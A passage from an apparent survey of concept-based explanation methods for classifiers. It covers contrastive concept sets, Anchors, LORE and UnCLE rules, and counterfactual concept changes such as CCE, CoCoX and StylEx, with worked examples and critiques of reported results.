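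The frogs that CLIP recognised seem to be a real example of this. With the orthogonal solution, "reptile" alone counted as sufficient in 94% of the images. Erasing one or two concepts rarely changed the prediction, and NaiveEnum found an average of 0.1 contrastive sets per image. The most common contrastive set applied to 10% of the images and had six members: "reptile", "insect" and "snail", plus "pigeon", "beef" and "wheat" with minus signs.

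Erasing concepts with SpLiCE gave nearly the opposite result. Erasing "reptile" alone changed the prediction in 99% of the images, and the most common sufficient set contained five concepts and applied to 2% of the images. The model and vocabulary were the same, so the redundancy depends at least partly on the erasure method. The orthogonal solution keeps "snail" and "insect" at their old values when it removes "reptile", which may restore some of the information the model needs to recognise a frog. SpLiCE rebuilds the representation from a handful of words, so removing one changes it substantially. Neither method clearly shows how CLIP recognises frogs, so a conclusion that holds under only one of them deserves little confidence.

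### What "minimal" and "guaranteed" depend on

In feature-level work, a guarantee means that a solver has proved something about every possible input. Concept-level work keeps the same definitions but replaces the proof with an experiment, whose results depend on how the investigator sets it up.

Minimal concept sets depend on the vocabulary as much as on the erasure method. Suppose {wheels} is a contrastive set, and the investigator then adds "tyre" to the vocabulary. The orthogonal solution now preserves "tyre" when it erases "wheels", so the prediction may not change until both are erased. In that case the minimal set grows although the model is the same. For some images, erasing the whole vocabulary leaves the prediction unchanged, so the empty set counts as sufficient and no contrastive set exists. Canizales and colleagues left such images out. For CLIP on RIVAL10, erasing all 150 concepts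 changed the prediction in at least 75% of the images under each erasure method. Since an image had to qualify under every method, the results may exclude a quarter of the images or more.

The lists are also incomplete. The researchers stopped XpEnum after 250 rounds, so a set may be missing from the output only because XpEnum had not found it yet. Stopping early doesn't affect the sets already found, but an incomplete list can't support claims such as "every explanation of this prediction involves the sea".

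Finally, the sets describe the head rather than the whole model. Canizales and colleagues took four contrastive sets and used an image generator to remove the same concepts from the pictures, such as the sea and freight from ships, or the racks and wildlife setting from deer. The classifiers still gave 96% of the edited images their original class. The removed concepts still had positive strength in the new representations, presumably because the encoder had inferred them from the rest of the picture. Reading {sea, freight} as "this would not have been a ship without the sea and the freight" will therefore usually be wrong about the photograph, even if the set is correct for the representation.

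### Pertinent positives and negatives

Erasure can only remove concepts, but a prediction sometimes depends on something being absent. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) borrows two terms for this from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is something whose presence is minimally sufficient for a conclusion, and a pertinent negative is something whose absence is necessary for it. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever may have flu or pneumonia. The absence of sputum and chills makes flu more likely, so sputum and chills are pertinent negatives.

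The method in that paper finds both for neural networks, but it was limited to simple cases such as black-and-white images, where adding something can mean switching on a blank pixel. It is less clear what adding something to a colour photograph means. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines additions as attributes that people recognise, such as a smile, high cheekbones or makeup in a portrait. It uses functions that increase as an attribute is added. The resulting explanations list attributes that are enough for the classification and attributes that would change it if added.

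A pertinent positive resembles a minimal sufficient set and is easy to misread. According to AIX360's *CEM MAF CelebA*, a software tutorial for the method, the classification would change if any one of the listed features were missing. Minimal sufficiency doesn't imply this. In the pickup example, {bed, wheels} is minimal, but a picture without wheels is still classified as a pickup if it shows a road. Removing a feature from the set is only guaranteed to change the classification when everything outside the set is removed too.

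The concept sets of Canizales and colleagues have no exact counterpart to a pertinent negative. The closest is a concept with a minus sign, such as "flight" for the cars. Erasing it raises its strength to zero, roughly its level in an average picture, which is a much smaller change than adding an aeroplane. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation, because both involve finding a change to the input that changes the output.

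## Sufficient conditions that hold with high probability

An investigator studying a closed model has to edit its inputs instead of its representations. Testing every possible edit is impossible, so the investigator has to estimate from a sample how often a set of concepts preserves the prediction. Anchors and LORE turn such samples into rules. Both methods were designed for features such as words, image regions or a loan applicant's age, but Liu and colleagues have since adapted them to concepts in a framework named UnCLE.

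### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published Anchors in 2018. It explains a prediction with a rule made up of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions that the original input meets, such as "cargo bed present" or "education no higher than high school". Precision is how often the model repeats its original prediction on altered inputs that satisfy the rule. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version of the method, defines it as

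$$\text{Precision}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_x(\cdot \mid r)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(z) = f(x)]\big]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $r$ the rule and $D_x$ the distribution from which the investigator draws altered versions $z$. The term in brackets is 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. Coverage is the share of all altered versions that satisfy the rule.

The user sets a precision threshold $\tau$, often 0.95, and a small error probability $\delta$. Anchors then looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach the threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$. The threshold limits how often the model's prediction may differ from the one being explained when the rule holds, and $\delta$ limits the risk of accepting a rule below the threshold because of an unrepresentative sample.

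The pickup model needs a cargo bed and at least one of wheels or a road. Suppose a picture has all three, and the investigator keeps each concept half the time, independently of the others, unless the rule fixes it. The rule "bed" then has a precision of 0.75, because wheels and road are both missing in a quarter of the samples. The rules "bed and wheels" and "bed and road" each have a precision of 1.

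Testing every possible rule takes too much computation when there are many predicates, so the search builds rules one predicate at a time. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a precursor of Anchors, adds whichever predicate gives the highest precision until the rule reaches the threshold. In the example, it would pick "bed" first, since "wheels" and "road" reach only 0.5 each, and then add either of the others. The user sees one of the two sufficient rules and isn't told that the other exists. *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) points out that a step-by-step search can also miss the best rule.

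The remaining problem is how many samples to draw. *Nothing Else Matters* uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an observed share in $n$ independent samples is off by more than $\epsilon$:

$$P\big(|\hat{p} - p| > \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

By this bound, estimating precision to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 samples, but estimating it to within 0.125 takes only 119. Comparing "bed" at 0.75 with "wheels" at 0.5 therefore takes far fewer samples than comparing two rules at 0.96 and 0.97. Giving every candidate the same number of samples wastes most of them.

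Anchors treats choosing among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each rule is an option with an unknown success rate, its precision. To test a rule, the investigator draws one altered input that satisfies it and queries the model. The test succeeds if the prediction stays the same. The algorithm, KL-LUCB, maintains a range of plausible precisions for each rule. In each round it tests the rule with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the rule whose range has the highest upper end. It stops once these two ranges overlap by no more than a set tolerance. Clearly worse candidates stop being sampled after a few tests. Even a rule that never fails needs 59 tests before an investigator can be 95% confident that its precision is at least 0.95.

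### LORE

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, train a simple model to imitate the opaque one around a single input, and take the explanation from the simple model. Their method, LORE, starts by making altered versions of the input with a genetic algorithm. It copies the input many times, swaps values between copies, replaces some values at random and keeps the copies that score best. Over ten rounds, one run favours versions that get the same decision as the original:

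$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z) = \mathbf{1}[b(z) = b(x)] + \big(1 - d(x,z)\big) - \mathbf{1}[z = x]$$

Here $b$ is the opaque model and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1, so the score rewards an unchanged decision and closeness to the original but penalises an exact copy. A second run favours versions that get a different decision. The two runs produce about 1,000 neighbours, half on each side of the model's decision boundary. LORE then trains a decision tree on these neighbours, with the opaque model's decisions as labels.

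*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) gives an example in which a bank's model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The clerk's path through the decision tree gives the rule "if age is 25 or under, job is clerk and income is 900 or less, then deny". Four other paths end in "grant". The clerk fails only one condition on each of two paths, one requiring an income above 900 and the other a different kind of job. The remaining two paths require an age over 25 and one further change. LORE keeps only the paths with the fewest failed conditions, so it returns the first two as counterfactual rules. Anchors returns a single rule and no counterfactuals, which the paper stresses as an advantage of LORE.

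LORE keeps only the shortest changes, so it can omit longer ones that also change the output. In a tree for the pickup model, for example, removing the bed would change the output, and so would removing both the wheels and the road. LORE would report only the removal of the bed, because the alternative takes two changes.

A more serious weakness is that LORE's rules hold exactly for the tree but only approximately for the opaque model. On data about 1,000 German credit applicants, the tree and the model made the same decision about the applicant being explained 92.5% of the time, averaged over three types of model. In the other 7.5% of cases, LORE explained a decision the model had not made. Anchors avoids this problem because it measures precision on the model itself.

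Guidotti and colleagues criticise Anchors for requiring the user to set a precision level, and call LORE parameter-free. But LORE also has settings, such as the number of neighbours and rounds, for which they chose default values. The Anchors threshold is useful because it lets the reader know what standard the rule had to meet.

### From features to concepts with UnCLE

Applied to an image, Anchors and LORE normally divide it into superpixels, small patches of similar pixels, and mask some of them. The resulting rules mention fragments of a truck. Liu and colleagues observed that both methods only need yes-or-no predicates and a way to make inputs that match them, so concepts can replace the fragments without any change to the learning algorithm. UnCLE works in five steps:

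1. A model extracts the concepts in the input. For images, SAM outlines objects and parts. For film reviews, a language model lists concepts that a professional critic would connect with the verdict, such as believable characters.
2. The explanation method draws a string of zeros and ones that fixes which concepts the next sample should contain.
3. A generative model produces an input to match. Blended Latent Diffusion, an image editor, paints over the unwanted objects, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes a new sentence.
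4. The opaque model labels the new input.
5. The original learner, such as Anchors' bandit algorithm or LORE's decision tree, receives the strings and the labels and returns a rule about concepts.

The learner receives only the strings, not the pictures or sentences. If the image editor leaves the wheels in place when the string has a 0 for them, the learner will treat the picture as one without wheels. Liu and colleagues therefore tested the edits separately. For text, they took 250 sentences from each of four datasets, had DeepSeek-V3 write ten variants of each sentence and used another model to check the variants for the specified concepts. In two of the datasets, the concepts were names of people, places and organisations that human annotators had marked. For images, they used photographs with labelled objects and checked the edits with an object detector.

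| Data | Edits that matched the specified concepts |
|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (names in news text) | 97.5% |
| OntoNotes (names in mixed text) | 98.1% |
| Film reviews | 97.7% |
| Fake news | 94.7% |
| COCO (photographs) | 98.1% |

The reported average is 96.8%, although these five figures average 97.2%. A smaller language model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, scored 91 to 92% on the text datasets. Errors at that rate could push the measured precision of a truly sufficient rule below 0.95, and Anchors might then add an unnecessary condition.

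The check suggests that the edits do what the string specifies, but it has gaps. On film reviews and fake news, GPT-4o both extracted the concepts and judged whether the new sentences had them, so its errors in identifying concepts could have gone unnoticed. On photographs, the check used objects that people had labelled, whereas in use UnCLE works with SAM's segments. The check also doesn't test whether everything that should have stayed the same did. The published text prompt has slots for the dataset and the concepts but none for the original sentence. If Liu and colleagues used it as printed, DeepSeek-V3 wrote new film reviews instead of editing the one they wanted to explain, and the rules would describe short reviews in general more than the neighbourhood of that review.

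### Coverage, precision and cost

Liu and colleagues compared Anchors and LORE with their UnCLE versions on two text classifiers, three image classifiers and Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answered yes-or-no questions about pictures. Averaged over all of them, coverage rose by 11.2 percentage points for Anchors and 9.5 for LORE, and precision by 13.0 and 10.6. The coverage of Anchors' rules rose most on text:

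| Model and task | Coverage with features | Coverage with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 3.9% | 24.5% |
| BERT, fake news | 4.1% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, film reviews | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, fake news | 3.4% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, questions about pictures | 10.5% | 21.8% |

Some of this gain may arise simply because shorter rules cover more samples. If every predicate holds half the time, a rule with two predicates covers 25% of the samples and a rule with five covers about 3%. A sentence has far more words than concepts, so a rule about words usually needs more predicates.

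For Qwen2.5-VL, the precision of Anchors rose from 75.4% to 93.1% with concepts, and that of LORE from 64.7% to 73.2%. Even with concepts, more than a quarter of LORE's predictions about covered inputs were wrong. The 75.4% for Anchors is puzzling, because the method is supposed to return only rules that reach its precision threshold, which is normally 0.95 under the default settings that Liu and colleagues used. Perhaps the search often ended without a qualifying rule, or the test inputs came from a different distribution than the search inputs.

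They also compared UnCLE with earlier concept-based methods by how often an explanation correctly predicts whether the model will keep its output on an altered input. This time they combined UnCLE's attributions, sufficient conditions and counterfactuals into one explanation. Each cell shows the accuracy of the best earlier method, then UnCLE's:

| Image classifier | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | CUB-200 (birds) |
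|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 82.7% → 92.4% | 84.6% → 92.1% | 76.8% → 89.3% |
| ViT | 83.4% → 91.6% | 84.1% → 92.6% | 74.3% → 90.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% → 90.2% | 79.7% → 91.5% | 77.4% → 89.1% |

On film reviews, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 92.6% for BERT and from 78.3% to 90.7% for DeepSeek-V3. On fake news, it rose from 81.4% to 91.8% for BERT and from 75.4% to 87.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

UnCLE's attributions alone were about 6.5 points better than the best earlier method, and the combined explanation added another 4.5, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on rules. The altered inputs in this comparison were concept-level edits, the kind UnCLE learns from, which probably helped it. The result held up when Liu and colleagues changed the set-up. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.3% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the generator, and to 91.9% with a correlated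 concept added to the vocabulary.

Generating new inputs takes time. These are the averages per explanation on image data:

| Method | Altered inputs | Seconds | Altered inputs with UnCLE | Seconds with UnCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 193 | 3.75 | 71 | 7.67 |
| LORE | 851 | 6.87 | 873 | 13.45 |

Anchors needs fewer samples with concepts, presumably because there are fewer candidate rules and the good ones are easier to distinguish. Liu and colleagues put the monetary cost at zero because open models can do the editing on a single graphics card. The 873 edits for LORE averaged about 15 milliseconds each, which seems too fast for a diffusion model to have generated every image from scratch. Reusing images would explain the speed, since an image with six concepts has only 64 combinations. Generating a new image for every sample would probably take longer.

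### The sampling distribution

The rule for the pickup picture depends on how often the investigator keeps the other concepts. This table compares keeping each one half the time with keeping it nine times in ten:

| Rule | Precision (half) | Coverage (half) | Precision (nine in ten) | Coverage (nine in ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| wheels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
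| bed and wheels | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.81 |

With a threshold of 0.95, Anchors returns "bed and wheels" (or "bed and road") in the first case. In the second, "bed" also meets the threshold and has higher coverage, so Anchors returns "bed" alone. The model and the picture are the same in both cases. If the investigator keeps each concept with probability $p$, the precision of "bed" is $1-(1-p)^2$, and Anchors switches to "bed" alone when $p$ reaches about 0.78.

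The precision of "bed" also depends on how often the other concepts appear together, not just on how often each appears. Suppose wheels and road each appear in half the samples. If they always appear together, "bed" has a precision of 0.5, but if each sample contains exactly one of them, it has a precision of 1. Balancing the classes, as LORE does in its neighbourhood, changes precision too. Reweighting the nine-in-ten samples so that half are pickups would lower the precision of "bed" from 0.99 to 0.92, below the threshold.

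With UnCLE, the distribution of images also depends on what the generative model tends to produce. Liu and colleagues prompt the image editor to "integrate this area into the background". If the background behind the wheels is a road, removing the wheels will tend to produce more road, so the investigator will rarely see how the model being explained behaves when both the wheels and the road are missing.

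Precision depends on which concepts the investigator lists, even when every concept is kept half the time so that all combinations are equally likely. If the investigator lists front wheels and rear wheels as separate concepts and either is enough for the model, the precision of "bed" rises from 0.75 to 0.875, although the model hasn't changed.

*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* instead bases its rules on the distribution of the original data, and criticises Anchors for introducing a separate one. This is well justified because precision then estimates how often a rule will hold for the inputs the model receives. But it shows less well what the model relies on. Nearly every real truck has wheels, so "bed" would easily pass as a sufficient condition, hiding the model's need for wheels or a road. And if a cab nearly always comes with a cargo bed in the data, "cab"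 could pass as a sufficient condition even if the model ignores cabs.

The intended use of the rule is a better justification for the choice of sampling distribution. A company that sorts photographs of ordinary roads can reasonably sample from such photographs. An auditor who wants to know how the model classifies trucks on blocks in a repair shop should often remove the wheels and road, even if their absence is rare in the data. Since one explanation may serve both, it would help to report its precision under at least two distributions.

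The precision of a rule that never fails does not depend on the distribution. If a rule has a precision of exactly 1 under one distribution that gives every combination of concepts a nonzero probability, then no combination violates it, so its precision is 1 under every other distribution. "Bed and wheels" is such a rule and is also a sufficient set in the logical sense.

### Probable and guaranteed, local and global

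A rule with a precision of 0.99 can be mistaken for one that always holds, because a test may not turn up any failures. UnCLE's version of Anchors drew an average of 71 altered images. If an investigator used all 71 to test the rule "bed" under nine-in-ten sampling, there would be a 49% chance of seeing no failure. The failures are also systematic. The rule fails whenever the wheels and the road are both missing, so a user with many such pictures would find it wrong on all of them.

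When there are few concepts, an investigator can get closer to a guarantee by testing every combination. The example film review in Liu and colleagues' paper has four concepts and therefore 16 combinations. Testing all 16 would still leave uncertainty about the effect of wording, because many different sentences share each combination.

Explanations shown to users can omit the qualification that a condition is sufficient only with high probability. In their user study, Liu and colleagues told participants that the model "will" give the same label if the highlighted area remains. *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (2021) turns Anchors rules into sentences for residents, but mentions only the first three features of longer rules. The precision that Anchors estimated does not apply to the shortened rule. Shortening "bed and wheels" to "bed" would lower the precision from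 1 to 0.75 under half-time sampling.

A coverage of 24% means that the rule applies to 24% of the altered versions of one input, not to 24% of all film reviews. Such rules are local, whereas the global rule for the pickup model would be "bed and (wheels or road)". Ciravegna and colleagues' Logic Explained Networks provide global rules like this over concepts. Liu and colleagues object that these networks offer only global explanations, which they consider impractical for complex models.

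The evidence for that objection is mixed. Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE's local trees with a single tree for all the cases in a test set. On data about criminal defendants, the single tree had 12 levels, while LORE's trees averaged fewer than five. But the single tree agreed with the opaque model on 90% of the explained cases, compared with 94% for LORE, although it had the advantage of being trained on data that included those cases. The single tree's main drawback was its size, and a global rule might be short enough to read if it used a dozen well-chosen concepts instead of raw features.

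## Counterfactual concept changes

An applicant whose loan a model has refused will usually care more about what would have led to approval than about which conditions guarantee a refusal. LORE's counterfactual rules provide this information for features such as income. A counterfactual concept change gives concepts new values and specifies the output that would follow. For example, a model that labels an animal "goat" might have labelled it "sheep" if the animal had wool and no horns or beard. A contrastive concept set such as {horns, beard} wouldn't specify the new label, and erasing concepts could remove the horns and beard but not add wool.

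Investigators who can edit the representation $z$ look for a weight $w_i$ for each concept vector $v_i$, positive to add the concept and negative to remove it, so that the head predicts a chosen target class $k'$:

$$\min_{w}\ \text{cost}(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{head}\Big(z + \sum_i w_i v_i\Big) = k'$$

Methods differ in how they measure the size of the change, in the limits they put on the weights, and in whether they also produce a changed image.

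### Scores for one class against another

"Why a beagle and not an English foxhound?" also involves two classes, but scores can answer it. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, score each concept by its contribution to the margin, which is the raw score of the predicted class minus that of a rival class. They find concepts with the same factorization as CRAFT, so an image $x$ contains an amount $u_i(x)$ of concept $i$. With $\hat{M}$ for the margin that the head computes from a representation rebuilt out of these amounts, the score is

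$$\text{CCI}_i(x) = u_i(x) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{M}(\alpha\, u(x))}{\partial u_i}\, d\alpha$$

The score for concept $i$ is the total change in the margin that comes from that concept as all concepts increase in proportion from zero to their actual amounts. A positive score favours the predicted class and a negative one favours the rival.

In an ImageNet classifier that often confuses beagles with foxhounds, one of the ten beagle concepts favoured the foxhound, although an ordinary importance score would count it as evidence for "beagle". Another concept raised the scores of both classes, so it had little effect on the choice between them despite being important for the beagle class. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts moved the margin between the classes in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. The scores behind this ranking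 also did better than ordinary importance scores, especially at finding concepts that favour the rival class.

These scores don't specify a counterfactual change. The formula multiplies by the amount present, so a concept absent from the image always scores zero. Wool scores zero in a photograph of a goat even if adding it would change the prediction to "sheep". The scores are closer to a counterfactual for concepts that are present. With a linear head, the integral is the margin gained per unit of the concept, so the score is the margin lost by removing it. If the margin is 2 and a concept scores 3, removing the concept reverses the preference between the two classes, at least for the rebuilt representation. The reader needs to know the margin to predict this reversal, and a third class might score higher than both.

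### The sparsest change and the nearest change

Suppose a model labels a photograph of a pickup "ship", and the score for "pickup" is 1.2 too low. The head is linear. Adding one unit of "cargo bed" closes the gap by 0.8, and adding one unit of "road" closes it by 0.5, where a unit is the largest amount of the concept found in the data. Any amounts $x$ of cargo bed and $y$ of road that satisfy

$$0.8x + 0.5y = 1.2$$

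bring the two classes level, and a tiny amount more changes the label. The best choice depends on what the investigator wants to minimise:

| Aim | Cargo bed | Road | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsest (fewest concepts) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Nearest (shortest distance) | 1.08 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| Sparsest, at most one unit of each | 1 | 0.8 | 1.28 |

Adding 2.4 units of road would also change only one concept, but by a larger amount. The nearest change uses the concepts in proportion to their gains, so the amount of cargo bed is $1.2 \times 0.8 / (0.8^2 + 0.5^2)$, or about 1.08. With a cap of one unit, neither concept is enough alone, so the sparsest change uses both. Several pairs work, from 0.875 of cargo bed with a full unit of road to a full unit of cargo bed with 0.8 of road. The table shows the pair with the smallest total.

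The distances assume that the two concept vectors are perpendicular and equally long. If their cosine similarity is 0.8 instead, the nearest change adds 1.92 units of cargo bed and *removes* 0.67 units of road, although road raises the score for "pickup". This happens because adding cargo bed now also moves the representation far in the direction of road, and removing some road reduces the total distance. A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the road counted against "pickup". Minimising the number of concepts changed, or the sum of the amounts, avoids this here.

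Finding the smallest set of concepts to change requires searching through combinations, so most methods instead penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which makes many weights exactly zero. This sum only approximates the number of concepts, so when a change must raise the target class's score above those of several other classes at once, the change with the smallest sum may involve more concepts than necessary.

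### Fault-lines

Akula, Wang and Zhu (2020), in *CoCoX*, borrow the term "fault-line" from cognitive psychology, where it refers to the features people focus on when they imagine how things could have gone differently. In their method, a fault-line is a minimal set of concepts to add to an image or delete from it so that the classifier switches to a class the user names. Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, give the algorithm:

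1. Find the image regions that matter most for each class. The method uses Grad-CAM, which weights each of the network's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score.
2. Cluster regions with similar activations. Each cluster becomes a concept.
3. Train a concept vector for each cluster, and use TCAV to keep the concepts that influence the predicted class or the target class.
4. Search for changes $\delta_{\text{pred}}$ to the concepts of the predicted class and $\delta_{\text{alt}}$ to those of the target class:

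$$\min_{\delta_{\text{pred}},\,\delta_{\text{alt}}}\ \alpha D(\delta_{\text{pred}}, \delta_{\text{alt}}) + \beta \|\delta_{\text{pred}}\|_1 + \lambda \|\delta_{\text{alt}}\|_1$$

The term $D$ penalises a change until the target's score exceeds that of the original class by a set margin. *CX-ToM* states this with the classes reversed, which must be a slip, because the original class starts ahead and no change would be needed. The other two terms keep the number of changed concepts low. In the published illustrations, adding stripes changes the prediction from dog to thylacine, an extinct striped marsupial, and removing bumps changes it from toad to frog. The goat example requires adding wool and removing the beard and horns.

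The procedure found 57 concepts for 80 ImageNet classes. Akula and colleagues removed noisy concepts and noisy fault-lines by hand because they had no automatic way to filter them. The illustrations therefore depend on human judgement as well as the method, and anyone who runs the algorithm on a new model will probably need to do the same cleaning.

The search may also fail to add some concepts. As *CX-ToM* describes it, the search multiplies the network's activations by factors computed from the concept vectors. An activation of zero stays at zero whatever the factor, and VGG-16, the network in these experiments, sets all negative activations to zero. If an activation for wool is zero for the photograph of the goat, the search can't increase it. Adding a multiple of the concept vector instead would avoid this problem.

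### Correcting a mistake with weighted concepts

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, do add concept vectors. Their method, CCE, starts from an input that the model got wrong and looks for the concept changes that would have produced the correct label $y$:

$$\min_{w}\ L_{\text{CE}}\Big(y,\ \text{head}\big(z + \sum_i w_i\, d_i^{\max} v_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \|w\|_1 + \beta \|w\|_2 \quad \text{with} \quad w_i^{\min} \le w_i \le w_i^{\max}$$

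The cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$ is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Each $v_i$ comes from a linear classifier trained on about 100 images with the concept and 100 without. The concept's highest score in the data is $d_i^{\max}$, so a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of the concept found in the data. Abid and colleagues started with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur, and dropped the two that the linear classifiers detected with less than 70% accuracy.

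The limits on the weights are meant to keep the changes realistic. With $s_i$ for the concept's score in the image, which is above zero if the linear classifier detects the concept, the upper limit is

$$w_i^{\max} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_i > 0 \\ (d_i^{\max} - s_i)/d_i^{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A concept that is already present can't be added, and an absent one can't be raised above the highest level in the data. Likewise, an absent concept can't be removed, and a present one can't be lowered below the lowest level in the data. The algorithm takes a gradient step, resets any weight that has crossed a limit to that limit, and repeats. The whole process takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on an ordinary processor.

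The limits exclude some sensible explanations. In the paper's opening example, a model mistakes a zebra for a dog because its stripes are faint. If the linear classifier detects the stripes, the default limit prevents CCE from adding more of them, so CCE can't give this explanation. Abid and colleagues mention a looser setting that would permit it.

CCE also favors a correct label but does not require one. In the pickup example with caps of one unit, a penalty $\alpha$ above about 0.25 stops the search before the label changes, because near the boundary another unit of road lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.25. With the much smaller default penalties, the search pushes both concepts to their caps and gains 1.3, although 1.2 would be enough. An investigator should therefore check that the label has changed, and can then reduce the weights until it is about to change back.

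#### Planted correlations

To test CCE, the researchers trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal, each on data containing a misleading correlation. In one training set, for example, every dog was in snow. The researchers took 50 photographs of dogs without snow that the network trained on this set had misclassified. They knew the right explanation was that adding snow would correct the mistake.

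| Method | Planted concept among the top three | Typical rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% | 82.7 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.6 |
| CCE, one concept at a time | 91% | 2.0 |
| CCE | 95% | 1.9 |
| CCE on networks without the planted correlation | 4% | 32.3 |

The last row is the most convincing evidence. The photographs lacked snow whichever network classified them, so a method that simply listed missing concepts would have named snow for the control networks too. When the vocabulary did not contain the planted concept, CCE returned concepts that resemble it or tend to occur with it. These can be useful hints, but a user could easily mistake them for the planted concept itself.

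The 1,000 photographs provide somewhat weaker evidence than 1,000 independent tests would, because the head of these networks is linear. Adding a unit of snow therefore changes a given class's score by the same amount in every photograph. If CCE finds snow for one misclassified dog, it will probably find it for most of the others, so the experiment is closer to 20 tests than to 1,000. Trying the concepts one at a time also did nearly as well as searching over all of them together, presumably because there was only one concept to find in each network.

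In another test, half the dog photographs included water and the other half included a bed. When concepts were scored one at a time, the suggested changes included adding both water and a bed, even for a dog already standing in water. With the limits in place, water ranked lower for that photograph, and bed ranked lower for a photograph of a dog on a bed.

#### Skin and chest images

Abid and colleagues also applied CCE to a classifier for 114 skin conditions that was right only 20% of the time. For allergic contact dermatitis, its training set had 259 images of the lightest skin tones and 24 of dark skin. The classifier got 24 test images of this condition on dark skin wrong. For 23 of them, CCE gave "dark skin type" one of the three largest negative weights, meaning that removing this concept would help correct the mistake. Developers can use this result to decide which images to collect,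 although patients can't act on it.

In the other medical test, a network had learned to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from frontal chest X-rays only. The researchers picked 150 side-view images that it misclassified, and "lateral view" had the largest negative weight in every one. If the head is linear, removing "lateral view" moves every prediction in the same direction, either towards pneumothorax or away from it, so it can't correct both missed cases and false alarms. All 150 mistakes would have to be of the same kind. The network may well have treated side views as a sign for or against the disease, but the perfect score is less impressive than it looks because one such bias would produce the same answer 150 times. Running the same edit on side views that the network classified correctly would show how many new mistakes the correction causes.

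### Finding attributes by generating them

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which generates the changed picture and finds the attributes in the process. The picture shows what an edited representation would look like, which a list of weights doesn't. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator that computes each picture from a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Changing one coordinate often changes one visible property, such as whether an animal's mouth is open.

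An ordinary generator may leave out details that matter to the classifier. If it learns to draw convincing retinas without the signs of a disease, nobody can use it to explain a classifier for that disease. StylEx therefore trains the generator together with an encoder that turns real photographs into the generator's input, and includes the classifier $C$ in the training. The generator receives the classifier's output for each photograph $x$, and the training penalises a rebuilt photograph $x'$ that the classifier treats differently:

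$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

This divergence is zero when the two outputs are identical. Other terms reward realistic pictures and accurate reconstruction.

A search called AttFind then looks for coordinates that, when changed, raise the classifier's score for a class $y$. It takes photographs that the classifier puts in other classes, moves each coordinate up and down in each photograph, and records the change in the score for $y$. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect. Next it sets aside the photographs on which that coordinate had a large effect, since they already have an explanation, and repeats the search on the rest. This helps it find attributes that matter for only a minority of photographs.

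For a single photograph, StylEx can show the most influential attributes one at a time, or change them together until the label flips. In the second mode, it next changes whichever attribute has the largest effect given those already changed. This is much faster than trying all combinations, but it can fail when attributes affect the label only in combination. Suppose a classifier labels a leaf "sick" only if it has both spots and yellowing. In a healthy leaf with neither, adding just one has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing either first.

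For a classifier of cats and dogs, the attributes included the shape of the eyes, an open mouth, and pointed or dropped ears. Nobody supplied these attributes in advance, and a person had to name them after looking at the pictures. This takes less guesswork than naming a concept from a collection of image crops, because the person sees the same photograph with one thing changed. The method also works for properties such as size and colour that don't occupy a separate region. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* takes a similar approach to eight prediction tasks with retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye, and chest X-rays. It shows the altered images to a panel from several disciplines, so that their hypotheses can include social as well as biological causes.

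### Steering a diffusion model with a few concepts

Newer generators mostly use diffusion, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps. A classifier can steer this process, with the gradient of the target class's score indicating at each step how to change the image to raise that score. The resulting image may look convincing even though the head, feathers, colour and floor have all changed slightly, and a viewer can't tell which change mattered. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) restricts the steering to a few concepts.

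CoLa-DCE first compares the image's encoding at one of the classifier's layers with those of a large reference set. It finds the nearest image that the classifier puts in a different class and uses that class as the target. It then computes the gradient of the target's score at this layer. Each channel in the layer responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the image, and CoLa-DCE treats each channel as a concept. It keeps the $k$ channels with the largest total gradients and sets the gradient to zero in all other channels and at any position where it is small. The remaining gradient guides a diffusion model in generating the new picture. The user gets this picture, a map of where each concept should change, and example images for each concept.

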